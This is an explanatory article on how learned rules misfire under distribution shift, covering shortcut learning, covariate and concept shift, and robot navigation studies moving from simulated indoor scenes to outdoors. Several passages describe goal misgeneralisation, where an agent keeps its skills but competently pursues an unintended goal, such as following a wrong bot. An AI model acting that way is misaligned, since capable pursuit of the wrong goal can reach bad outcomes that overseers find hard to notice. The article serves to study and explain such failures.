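# When AI systems trained indoors go outdoors: how learned rules transfer to new environments and how they misfire

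## What a system learns in one place and carries to another

Machine learning is a way of making software by adjusting it to examples instead of writing out its instructions. Engineers collect situations with known answers, or build an environment in which an agent can practise, and an algorithm changes the numbers inside the system until it does well in training. People then use the system somewhere else, such as when a robot that practised in rooms goes to work in a garden. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Researchers call inputs or settings unlike the training ones out-of-distribution (OOD).

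The system carries over learned heuristics, which are rules of thumb it acquired in training because they worked there. Nobody wrote these rules down, and researchers mostly have to infer them from the system's behaviour. The rule "an upright surface is a wall" works well in a corridor, but training in corridors provides no information about whether it works outdoors.

### How training selects a rule

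*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning algorithm as a search through a large family of functions, one for each setting of the system's internal numbers, for one that scores well on the training data. If two functions score equally well in training but give different outputs in a new environment, the training score cannot determine which one the system learns. That depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and partly on inductive bias, the built-in tendency of an algorithm or architecture to produce some functions rather than others.

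For an agent, the function is a policy, which maps observations to actions. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of each action a in a state s. The score is the reward, a number the agent receives as it acts, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total. The agent receives reward only in situations that occur in training, so an agent trained only in kitchens loses no reward for a policy that would do something absurd on a lawn.

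*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment that trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore separate the two: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. People would use shape, but the network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects. The network's architecture contributed to this, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned to use position.

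Position was a shortcut, a learned heuristic that relies on a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer in training. Shortcuts can arise from a broader condition called underspecification, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the system learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a more familiar problem, in which a system needs the bad cue to get the best possible training score. Its example of the familiar problem is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may record a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image does not contain, so a system that ignored it would score worse in training. Under underspecification, a sound rule would score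 just as well, but training may still produce a different one.

To detect this, researchers can train the same system several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues did so for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The copies scored about the same on held-out data from the training setting but differently on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary score leaves out. This suggests that the training data did not force one bad rule on every copy, since the copies should then all have failed in the same way.

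Smaller experiments show the competing rules more cleanly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models learned to judge strings of brackets and could do so by either of two rules, "the brackets nest properly" or "there are as many opening as closing ones". The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, so on a test made entirely of such strings, a model that learned nesting scores 100% and one that learned counting scores 0%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports some language-model training runs that never settled on one rule. Their accuracy on familiar data stayed steady, while their out-of-distribution accuracy swung up and down as they shifted between rules.

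Testing a system in a new setting is therefore more informative than testing it where it was trained. Zero-shot transfer means using a system in a new setting without further training there. Kirk and colleagues define the term strictly, ruling out even collecting data from the new setting beforehand. They also point out that much research on game-playing and simulated agents had tested each policy in the same environment it was trained in, which does not measure transfer.

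### What can change between two places

Write x for an input, meaning what the system observes, and y for the right answer. The training distribution P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that input together with that answer, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input turns up, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is given the input. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) sorts the simple kinds of shift by which factor changes.

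In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a system might be trained to find chairs in photographs of living rooms and then used on photographs of gardens. The new photographs have hard sunlight and leaves in them, but the correct label for a picture of a chair is still "chair".

Concept shift is the reverse. P(x) stays the same but P(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. For a caretaker system that inspects floors and reports faults, a puddle indoors means a leaking pipe, but the same puddle on a patio means that it rained.

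The joint distribution can also be split as P(y) P(x|y), which gives label shift, or what Kouw and Loog call prior shift. Here the proportions of the classes change, but each class looks the same as before. For example, a system might name insects from close-up photographs on white card. People mostly catch houseflies indoors and bees outdoors, but a housefly on the card looks the same wherever it came from. Label shift can still change the best answer for a given picture. If a blurred photograph fits a fly and a bee equally well, "fly" is right 90% of the time where flies outnumber bees nine to one, and 10% of the time where the proportions are reversed.

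Each type of shift calls for a different repair. Under covariate shift, engineers can give each training example the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that examples typical of the new place count for more. This requires only unlabelled inputs from the new place. Under label shift, the weight is P_new(y)/P_old(y), and engineers need only the proportions of each answer in the new place. Under concept shift, Kouw and Loog write, adaptation is impossible without labelled data from the new place, because nothing else shows how inputs and answers now go together. Weighting also fails for inputs that never occurred in the old place, because P_old(x) is zero and there are no old examples of them to weight. In zero-shot transfer, a system has none of these data from the new place and must rely on the rule it already has.

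In practice, a move to a new environment rarely involves only one type of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) repeats the criticism that assuming covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses shifts in which one follows the other. Kouw and Loog expect that learning in the general case will often be impossible unless the two places are related in a way that a method can exploit.

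### Red, round things in a house and a garden

In an invented example, a household system has to pick out food. The house has 50 red, round things, of which 49 are apples and one is a rubber ball. Trained there, the system learns the rule "red and round means food", which is right about 49 of the 50, or 98%. The system then goes into the garden, which also has 50 red, round things, but only five are apples and the other 45 are balls and inedible berries. The same rule is now right about five of the 50, or 10%.

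If colour and shape are all the system can observe, this is a concept shift. The input "red and round" is the same in both places, and P(food | red and round) has dropped from 0.98 to 0.10. But suppose that apples have a dimple at the stalk, that nothing else in either place has one, and that the system can see it:

| Red, round thing | In the house | In the garden | Food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dimple | 49 | 5 | Yes, in both places |
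| Without a dimple | 1 | 45 | No, in both places |

The answers in the last column hold everywhere, and only the counts have moved. With the dimple included in x, the same event is a covariate shift. What looked like a change in the meaning of "red and round" was a change in the mix of things that are red and round:

P(food | red, round) = 1 × P(dimple | red, round) + 0 × P(no dimple | red, round)

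*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deliberately left education out of a model trained on census-style data from West Virginia, then applied the model in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Because education affects employment, the relationship between the model's inputs and employment, P(y|x), appeared to differ between the states. The study notes that recording an extra feature can cost less than gathering enough new data from the second place, but the feature helps only if the system uses it. A camera may capture every dimple clearly, but a system whose rule depends only on colour and shape will ignore them.

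More data from the house would not expose the problem. Collect 5,000 red, round things in the same proportions and 4,900 of them are apples, so the rule scores 98% again. Statistical theory makes the point exact. In a standard bound that Kouw and Loog give, the true error of a rule exceeds its measured error by at most

√[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of examples and |H| the number of rules under consideration. For one fixed rule and 95% confidence, that comes to about 19 percentage points with 50 examples and about 2 points with 5,000. The guarantee gets ten times tighter, and every bit of it concerns the house. Kouw and Loog add that the bound does not hold once the examples come from one distribution and the use from another. Geirhos and colleagues observe the same thing in practice: shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by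 orders of magnitude, and systematic biases remain even in very large and varied collections.

A system that learned to look for the dimple would have scored 100% in the house, but the rubber ball is worth only two points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this form for agents that learn from reward. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, and let ε be how far short of the best possible average reward training may stop, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy that training could accept pursues the wrong goal in the new setting, because the other training situations provide no evidence against that goal. In the house α is 1/50, so a training run that stops two points short of perfect can stop at "red and round". The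 theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

Animals make the same error. For *The feeding habit of sea turtles influences their reaction* (2016), Fukuoka, Yamane and colleagues fixed cameras to sea turtles off Japan and recorded 46 encounters with drifting rubbish. The turtles ate the rubbish in 23 of them, all but one deliberately, and most of what they ate was soft plastic. They approached the rubbish much as they approach jellyfish.

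### Working, breaking down, or going wrong competently

A rule learned in one environment may still work in a new one. If it doesn't, the system may be unable to do anything useful, which for an agent is a capability failure, or it may act as competently as before while following a rule that no longer fits.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, it was accompanied by a scripted bot that always took the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot, which worked even for orders it had not met before. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles just as skilfully and incurred penalties. This last failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue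 an unintended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

Competent error is the hardest of these failures to notice because the agent moves smoothly and finishes what it starts, so it appears to be working. An onlooker has to know what the agent should have done to see the mistake, whereas anyone can see that an agent stuck at the edge of a map has failed.

Aggregate scores can also conceal a model's reliance on a misleading cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested text classifiers on examples where such a cue agreed with the right label, was absent, or contradicted the label. Ordinary training gave 87.0%, 75.9% and 57.4% accuracy, respectively, while a method designed to resist shortcuts gave 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. The classifier that relied on the cue still had the higher average across the three conditions, 73.4% to 70.4%. Automatic warnings don't yet solve this problem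 either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared algorithms that try to predict how well a model will perform in a new setting, and found that they failed on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between a category and some incidental attribute. The failure did not appear on groups without such a correlation.

Whether a system loses its capabilities or competently pursues the wrong goal affects how dangerous the failure is, as well as how easy it is to detect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent risks causing only accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik (2019) concludes in *2-D Robustness* that robustness needs two axes, one for capability and one for whether that capability serves the intended objective. He adds that for some systems,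 total confusion in a new environment would be preferable to competence at the wrong thing.

The boundary between lacking a capability and having the wrong objective is not always sharp. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked why a classifier that mislabels a doctored picture of a panda is an example of the first when it could equally be an example of the second. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in systems that only classify. The distinction matters in practice for agents that plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. Better predictions would probably fix some incompetence, but if the ratings are systematically off, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong result.

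## A walking robot trained in simulated homes and sent outdoors

In *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal*, Truong, Zitkovich and colleagues (2023) trained Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to find its way through simulated homes and offices, then had it walk between real buildings, past bushes, parked cars and pedestrians. The training used no outdoor data, and the simulator had no slopes or pavements. Early versions failed outdoors in three ways, each linked to something that is nearly always true indoors. With the team's fixes, the robot reached its goal in every run of the final test, partly thanks to help from a person using a satellite image.

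### What the robot practised

In the task, called point-goal navigation, the robot starts in an unfamiliar place, receives the goal's position relative to its own, and has to get within 0.425 metres of it. The policy's inputs are the distance and heading of the goal, its previous action, and a depth image, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. Its outputs are a forward speed and a turning speed. Boston Dynamics' controller turns these into leg movements, so the policy didn't have to learn to walk.

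Using depth images instead of colour images removed much of the distribution shift between indoors and outdoors. A lawn and a carpet look very different in a photograph, but a depth camera registers both as flat surfaces. The policy therefore couldn't learn rules based on the colours and textures of rooms, as a robot guided by an ordinary camera can.

The robot trained in more than 1,000 three-dimensional scans of real interiors, including their furniture and clutter. Paths averaged about 8 metres, and the longest was about 30. Training lasted 500 million steps, or almost eight years of walking at two steps per second. The simulator could run that many steps because it left out the physics of the legs. It moved the robot directly to its next position, or left it in place if something was in the way.

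The robot earned a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and smaller rewards whenever it got closer along a walkable route. It lost a little reward for every step and for collisions, and more for moving backwards. Because progress was measured along the walkable route rather than in a straight line, the robot earned nothing for pressing against a wall with the goal behind it.

The depth images had a range of 3.5 metres, and the team set every pixel beyond that to white. That range covers much of what matters for the robot's next move in a furnished room. Outdoors, it covers the next seven seconds of walking at the robot's top speed of half a metre per second.

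### Three indoor rules that misfired

In a Google blog post that shares the paper's title, Truong and Yu (2023) report that they first built a maze outdoors from objects normally found indoors, and the robot got through it. Evidently the robot could navigate in the open air, but it then came to a large slope and could not get up it.

Floors in homes are level, so in training a surface that rose in front of the camera was something to walk around. Outdoors, the robot treated slopes as large obstacles and avoided them, because a slope also fills the depth image with nearby surface. The image had enough information to distinguish a slope from a wall, since the distance to an upright wall stays roughly constant from bottom to top, while the distance to a slope grows. But like the dimple on the apples in the earlier example, this cue was of little use in training, because the simulated homes had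 hardly any slopes.

The team tilted the simulated camera at random, by up to 30 degrees up or down, instead of building hills into the simulator. If a camera is half a metre above a level floor and points straight ahead, the centre of its image never meets the floor. If the camera tilts down by 20 degrees, the centre meets the floor at 0.5/sin 20°, or about 1.5 metres, and the floor rises through the picture much as a 20-degree ramp would in front of a level camera. The simulated floor was still walkable, and the policy still earned reward for crossing it, so it no longer benefited from treating every rising surface as an obstacle. After this change, the robot walked up and down real slopes.

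Domain randomisation means varying the training environment at random so that a policy cannot rely on its accidental features. Here, the accidental feature was that the floor always appeared at the same angle, because both the camera and the floor were level. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), which presents a navigation model from the company Mistral, randomises camera pitch between 0 and 25 degrees, though its purpose is to let one model run on robots whose cameras point at different angles. Robots also mistake tall grass for a wall, and varying the camera's tilt would not fix this, because grass does stand upright in a depth image.

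The robot also failed to walk 100 metres forward, even across empty ground. Most goals in training had been a few metres away, and the policy was highly sensitive to the distance it received as input. A neural network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, so an input much larger than any in training can produce internal values outside the range the network was trained on. Truong and colleagues replaced the distance with its logarithm.

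The farthest goal in the outdoor test was 95 metres ahead and 45 metres to the left. Its distance is √(95² + 45²), or about 105 metres, which is 13 times the typical 8 metres in training. The new input is the natural logarithm of the distance, which is 4.65 for 105 metres and 2.08 for 8 metres, a ratio of only 2.2. Compared with the longest training paths, of about 30 metres, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.4, so the outdoor goal is still outside the training range, but by much less.

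The logarithm loses some precision at long range. Walking from 105 metres to 104 changes it by less than 0.01, whereas walking from 8 metres to 7 changes it by 0.13. This probably matters little, since a robot mainly needs to know the direction of a distant goal, and the network receives the heading separately.

Once the problems with slopes and distance were dealt with, the robot walked outdoors without hesitating, but it headed straight for the goal until something stopped it. Truong and colleagues suggest that walls prevent this indoors, because one is nearly always close enough to make the robot turn. Outdoors, the depth camera showed free space all around, and the robot followed the goal's direction into the bushes.

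The paper qualifies this explanation with "presumably", and no experiment isolates it. Another possible explanation is that the robot lacked information. It could see only 3.5 metres and had no map, so heading for the goal was a sensible first guess. The problem arises when the way is blocked and the robot has to search, because backing out of a wrong turn takes much longer when the goal is 100 metres away than when it is 8. Both explanations could be true, and the remedy addresses both.

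That remedy was a rough map, which the team calls a context map. It has a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each marked free or blocked, and a second layer that shows the robot and the goal. In simulation, the map came from the building's floor plan and was accurate. Outdoors, a person sketched it over a satellite image. The sketches left out cars, trees and chairs, and their openings did not line up with the real ones, so the policy still had to rely on its cameras for whatever stood directly ahead. An attention mechanism in the network learned how much weight to give different parts of the map and the depth image at each moment.

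### The outdoor test

The final test had three routes, and the robot attempted each one three times with the map and three times without it. The team switched off Spot's built-in obstacle avoidance so that it could not correct the policy's mistakes. An operator stood by to end any run in which a collision was about to happen, and that run would count as a failure. The straight-line distances below are calculated from the goal positions.

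| Route | Goal, from the start | Straight line | Without the map: success, average distance walked | With the map: success, average distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 m ahead, 16 m right | 41 m | 0%, 16.6 m | 100%, 63.4 m |
| 2 | 90 m ahead, 30 m left | 95 m | 0%, 9.7 m | 100%, 112.2 m |
| 3 | 95 m ahead, 45 m left | 105 m | 0%, 5.1 m | 100%, 129.8 m |

On the first route, the goal was to the robot's right, but the only short way through was a gap between two bushes to its left, out of sight from the start. Without the map, the robot went right and got stuck searching along the bushes. With the map, it climbed the slope to the gap and went through, then took a shortcut between a tree and a pole that the map didn't show. It also steered around pedestrians, who weren't on the map.

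The contrast between nine successes and nine failures is too sharp to be luck, but it is weaker evidence that the success rate is 100%. A robot that succeeds only 72% of the time would complete nine independent runs in a row about one time in twenty, and three attempts at the same route are not fully independent. The paper also describes the robot as navigating hundreds of metres, but the individual routes were between 63 and 130 metres long. Only the combined length of all three, about 305 metres, fits that description.

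### Why a planner failed with the same map

Truong and colleagues tested whether a conventional path planner would be enough when the map contains the route. They used RRT*, which grows a tree of random obstacle-free paths outward from the start and keeps replacing branches with shorter ones. They ran it on the sketched map and gave the resulting path, as a series of waypoints, to a policy that had learned in simulation to walk from one waypoint to the next.

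The robot reached each waypoint but missed the goal. The sketch showed the gap in the bushes slightly out of place, so the waypoints led the robot past the opening. RRT* treats the map as exact and will plan a path through a gap even if it is drawn two metres too far along. The waypoints also don't indicate that the robot was meant to go through a gap. The policy with the whole map could head for roughly the right area and use its cameras to find the opening.

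In simulated tests, the waypoint method tolerated little error. The robot reached 96.4% of its goals with exact waypoints, 77.3% with half a metre of noise in the waypoints, and 36.7% with one metre. A person drawing waypoints on a satellite image will often be off by a metre.

Still, the comparison is somewhat unfair to planners, because this one planned only once, on a fixed map. Many robots correct their map and replan as they move, and such a system might have detected the gap. Truong and colleagues did not test one outdoors, and they give no success rate for the planner they did test.

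### How much of the success belongs to the map

The person who draws the outdoor map knows where the robot should go. The sketch indicates preferred paths, and on the first route it includes the gap that the robot could not have seen from its starting point. The map therefore gives a policy with no outdoor experience a hint from a person who has some. The outdoor test compares a robot that has this hint about the route with a robot that has none.

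The team generated some maps without the hint by automatically extracting either the buildings or the roads from OpenStreetMap, a public digital map. These maps do not show small openings such as the gap in the bushes, so a person would have to add them. The team left navigating with automatic maps to future work, so the outdoor results don't separate the value of the map from the value of the hint drawn on it.

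The team also used knowledge of the outdoors when it chose the tilted camera and the logarithm, after seeing the robot fail on real slopes and over real distances. The training data was still indoor, but someone sending a robot into a third kind of place would not know beforehand which adjustments it needed.

Indoors, in simulation, it is possible to measure what an accurate map is worth. Over 1,200 test episodes, policies with the map reached the goal 95.4% of the time and policies without it 78.7%. Truong and colleagues then spoiled the map, either by shifting it or by pasting in patches of false obstacle and false free space, and concluded that the policy uses the map when it helps while "never underperforming a map-free approach". Their own figures don't quite bear this out:

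| Map given to the policy | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95.4% | 81.0 |
| False patches, 50% | 81.4% | 60.0 |
| Entirely blank | 79.8% | 59.8 |
| Shifted by 10% | 84.0% | 62.5 |
| Shifted by 20% | 73.2% | 51.6 |
| Policy trained without a map | 78.7% | 56.4 |

Path efficiency gives a full score only to runs that reach the goal by the shortest route. With the map shifted by 20%, both success and path efficiency fall below those of the policy that never had a map. The difference in success, 5.5 points, is smaller than the 8.2-point spread among the three training runs without a map, so it could be noise. The difference in efficiency, 4.8 points, is slightly larger than the corresponding spread of 4.4. With three training runs of each kind, these results don't prove that a badly shifted map does harm, but they don't support the claim that it "never" does.

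A shifted map could well be worse than a blank one. A blank map shows free space everywhere, so the policy relies on its cameras, whereas a shifted map shows walls across doorways. Training on shifted maps largely solves this problem. Policies trained on maps shifted by 20% still reached 93.3% of their goals when tested on such maps. With accurate maps, they took less efficient paths than the original policies, scoring 73.6 against 81.0.

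There is much less evidence for the other two remedies, the tilted camera and the logarithm. The paper's appendix examines noise in maps, routes and waypoints but has no separate test of either remedy. The evidence for them is Truong and Yu's before-and-after account, which has videos but no success rates. Every policy in the outdoor test used both remedies, including the one that failed all nine runs, so they were not enough without a map. The test doesn't show how much of the success with a map depended on them.

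### Outdoor navigation since 2023

Robots with simulation-trained policies now go much farther. In the Swiss Alps, a four-legged robot walked a 10.1-kilometre trail with 1,220 metres of descent and was autonomous 96.7% of the time (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*). It needed two major interventions, both at construction zones. Its policies for walking and local steering were trained in simulation, as Spot's steering had been. The system also used a vision-language model, a network trained on internet images and text. Every ten seconds, this model listed what was in the camera pictures and gave each item a risk, low for a gravel path and high for water. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision, which was already old when the paper appeared.

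The same robot made Spot's mistake when the team removed that information. Given a goal about 200 metres away and using only the shape of the terrain, it left the road and cut straight across the grass. Near a railway, it crossed the tracks and ended up in a dead end. In another comparison, Miki and colleagues moved the planned path so that it ran through bushes. A planner that used only geometry followed the path and got stuck, much as Spot had gone wrong by following its waypoints, while the full system found a way round.

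For the long hikes, an operator still chose the route by clicking points on a satellite image, which software then joined along known hiking paths. The steering policy only ever received a goal 8 metres ahead, so this setup doesn't solve the problem of distant goals.

Other work has addressed that problem directly. *ADEPT* (2025) tested a simulation-trained policy on a wheeled robot in kilometre-scale off-road trials, giving it a single distant goal per run. *GUIDE* (2026) gave a legged robot its goal once, at the start, and the robot got out of dead ends using only onboard sensors. Some simulation-trained policies therefore seem able to handle long distances and dead ends, even though Spot failed at both without its map.

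Researchers still differ in what they build into the simulator. Truong and colleagues took their result as evidence against building a new simulator for every new setting, and Truong (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Sim2Robot*, argues that a simulator needs to model only what generalisation requires. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanVerse*, instead built 160 simulated street scenes from city-tour videos. On 16 real routes averaging 24.6 metres, their policy succeeded 77.1% of the time on a wheeled robot and up to 89.7% on a four-legged one. The policy also covered 337 metres of public space with two human interventions, following GPS waypoints 10 metres apart. *QuadVerse* (2026) goes further by reconstructing the particular place where the robot will work. Its robot reached a coloured cone in 84% of 25 outdoor trials.

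In *UrbanVerse*, a policy trained with the same learning algorithm on streets generated from templates succeeded only 18.8% of the time on the wheeled robot. Training on outdoor scenery was evidently not enough, and the variety and realism of the layouts mattered a great deal. That may be part of why 1,000 scans of real interiors worked so well for Spot, though none of these studies compares how the same robot performs outdoors after indoor and outdoor training.

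Going from indoors to outdoors in a single trip remains hard. In the simulated benchmark *NavVerse* (2026), the leading model's success rate on one task fell from 17.65% in purely outdoor scenes to 3.64% in episodes that began indoors and ended outdoors. *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a real humanoid robot walked about 100 metres from an office lobby to a shop in the next building without a map. In the first run, the operator told the robot to cross the lobby, go through the glass door, turn right and continue to the shop at the foot of the building ahead. Spot got much the same help from its sketch. In the second, the operator told the robot only to go outside and find the shop, at the second building after a right turn out of the door, and a planning model worked out the steps.

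## A camera-guided robot that learned the look of one room

Spot's depth images contained no colours or textures, so its policy could not learn to depend on them, but a policy that uses an ordinary colour camera can. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) trained camera-guided policies in a single simulated photo studio, then tested them in four other indoor scenes and three outdoor ones. One policy reached 93% of its goals in the studio, 19% in the other indoor scenes and 25% outdoors. A policy trained with the team's own method, which trains the vision part of the system to respond more to a place's layout than to its appearance, reached 69% in the other indoor scenes and 61% outdoors.

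### What a policy can learn in one studio

The task was again point-goal navigation, with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. At each step, the policy received a colour image, the robot's speed and rate of turn, and the distance and direction of the goal. It then set the robot's forward and turning speeds. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal or hit something.

The policy had two parts. An encoder turned the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small action network turned the embedding and the other inputs into a movement. The team froze the encoder's weights before the robot entered the studio, so only the action network learned there. They could then swap encoders without changing the rest of the training.

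Within one room, a surface's colour is a good guide to what it is. If the studio floor always has the same colour, a robot that treats that colour as clear ground can earn as much reward as one that uses the shape of the space, but the colour rule fails when the floor changes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, demonstrated a similar shortcut on a real robot. They trained a control model on one instruction seen from camera position A and a second instruction seen from position B. When they gave the second instruction from position A, the robot carried out the first, because the model had learned to rely on the camera view and ignore the instruction.

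### Training an encoder on matching views

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues tried to remove a place's appearance from the embedding before the action network could use it. They used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder using information about which images belong together instead of labels.

To create matched pairs of images, the researchers first trained an agent that received the exact geometry of its surroundings and had no camera. They recorded its routes and replayed them in four simulated warehouse scenes with identical geometry. Some of the scenes had no background, or neither background nor floor. The researchers then paired images taken from the same position in different scenes, so that the obstacles stood in the same places in both images but the surroundings looked different.

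For an image i and its partner j, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

L(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

zᵢ is the embedding of image i, and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1. The sum covers every other image k in the batch of 8,192, including the partner, so the fraction is the partner's share of the total. The loss is low when the encoder gives partners similar embeddings and all other pairs dissimilar ones. Encoding the position of the obstacles lowers the loss, while encoding the colour of the warehouse wall raises it by making partners' embeddings less alike.

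In this standard form, the loss pushes apart all images that are not partners, even if they call for the same movement. Two different corners of a warehouse may both have a clear path ahead and a shelf on the left. The team measured this kind of likeness with simulated lidar, a laser scanner that records the distance to the nearest surface in many directions:

s = 1 − √[ Σ wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)² / Σ wₙ ]

The two scans' readings along beam n are aₙ and bₙ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight wₙ is 1 for beams inside the camera's view and falls towards 0.1 outside it. If the two scans differ by 0.1 along every beam, s is 0.9.

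The lidar similarity s then sets τ, called the temperature, for each pair of images that are not partners: τ = 0.1 + 9.9s. A higher temperature weakens the push. For example, two such pairs might both have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the lidar scans in the first pair are nearly the same (s = 0.9), τ is 9.0. If those in the second are quite different (s = 0.2), τ is 2.1. The push is proportional to exp(sim/τ)/τ, so within the same batch it is almost six times as strong for the second pair. Only the encoder's training uses lidar. The finished robot has its camera, its own speed and rate of turn, and the position of the goal.

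The loss resembles an earlier one from drone racing. *Contrastive Learning for Enhancing Robust Scene Transfer in Vision-based Agile Flight* (2023) used an adaptive contrastive loss to fly a drone through scenes its control policy had not trained in. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues could not compare the two methods directly because the drone method assumes a route fixed in advance.

The last design choice was to run the two stages of training in different places, with the encoder learning in the warehouses and the action network in the photo studio. A cue that happened to work only in the warehouses would do little to earn reward in the studio, so training favored an action network that used features that worked in both places.

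### Success in the studio, in new rooms and outdoors

The team trained five copies of the policy with each encoder and ran 100 episodes in every test scene. The table includes two general-purpose encoders: CLIP-ResNet, from a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and Meta's DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images. The team used its own warehouse images to train SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that makes matching pairs by distorting a single image, for example by changing its colours.

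| Encoder | Photo studio | New indoor scenes | Outdoor scenes | Change from studio to new rooms | Further change outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ResNet | 92.8% | 19.2% | 24.7% | −73.6 | +5.5 |
| DINOv2 | 82.0% | 38.4% | 14.2% | −43.6 | −24.2 |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 50.1% | 47.3% | −32.1 | −2.8 |
| New method | 83.8% | 68.7% | 60.9% | −15.1 | −7.8 |

With every encoder, performance fell more between the training room and other rooms than between those rooms and the street. Most of the failure therefore came from leaving the one room where the policy had practised, whether for a carpentry shop or a street. CLIP-ResNet and SimCLR did about as well outdoors as in new rooms, since differences of 5.5 and 2.8 points are well within the variation between training runs. DINOv2 did much worse outdoors than in new rooms.

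Success in the studio was no guide to any of this. CLIP-ResNet had the highest score there and the lowest in new rooms.

In another test, the team replaced the floor and background with two plain colours without changing the geometry. This is a nearly pure covariate shift, because the right movement from each position stayed the same. The success rate fell to 38.8% with CLIP-ResNet, 42.8% with DINOv2 and 39.4% with SimCLR, but stayed at 82.6% with the new method.

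The outdoor scenes were also simulated, and the team ran every scene, including the streets, once with a plain floor and once with a textured one. The outdoor column mostly measures the effect of unfamiliar surroundings on the camera image, and gives little evidence about slopes or long distances like those that made Spot fail.

A camera-guided robot can perform better outdoors than indoors. *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) describes a Spot robot that used colour cameras to position itself precisely in front of an object. In scenes it had not trained in, it lined up with the object 95% of the time outdoors and 91% indoors, and with the object's edge 85% of the time outdoors and 79% indoors. The paper attributes the difference to daylight, which gave the cameras better images. The robot was tested in only one outdoor scene,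 so something else about that scene could be responsible.

Tests with parts of the new method removed give some idea of what the lidar contributed. With matched warehouse views but neither the mismatch nor the lidar-based adaptive temperature, average success in unseen scenes was 50.2%. Adding the mismatch, which means training the two parts in different places and requires no extra sensor, raised it to 59.9%. The adaptive temperature added another 3.7 points, but results varied by about 8 points between runs, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

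### Floors, walls and ceilings

A street differs from a studio in so many ways that we cannot tell from the results above which difference disrupts a policy. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) changed one thing at a time. They trained eight types of agent to find an object such as a bed or a fridge in simulated houses, then altered each house without moving the walls, the furniture, the goal or the starting points.

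New materials on the walls, floor and ceiling cut average success from 94% to 66%. New lighting, a new sky, different-looking furniture and added clutter each left success between 89% and 94%. It makes sense that policies depend on the look of the walls, floor and ceiling, because these surfaces fill most of the image and show where the robot can go.

The size of a visual change did not reliably predict how much it harmed performance. Srivastava and colleagues tested one agent that had learned its vision without a pre-trained encoder. When they replaced its goal object with another of the same type, its success rate fell from 94% to 58%, although the image's colours changed by only about one step on a scale of 256. New lighting changed the colours by about five steps but did not harm this agent's performance. The agent had evidently learned to find one particular bed or fridge. Someone comparing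 photographs of the old and new places could easily miss a replaced object like this.

The 66% warrants caution because the effect of new surfaces varied widely between houses, and each house had only one set of new materials. Success fell from 96% to 87% in one house and from 90% to 32% in another. The goal also never moved within a house, so an agent could have used a patterned wall as a landmark. Some of the drop may come from losing such landmarks rather than from mistaking a floor for an obstacle.

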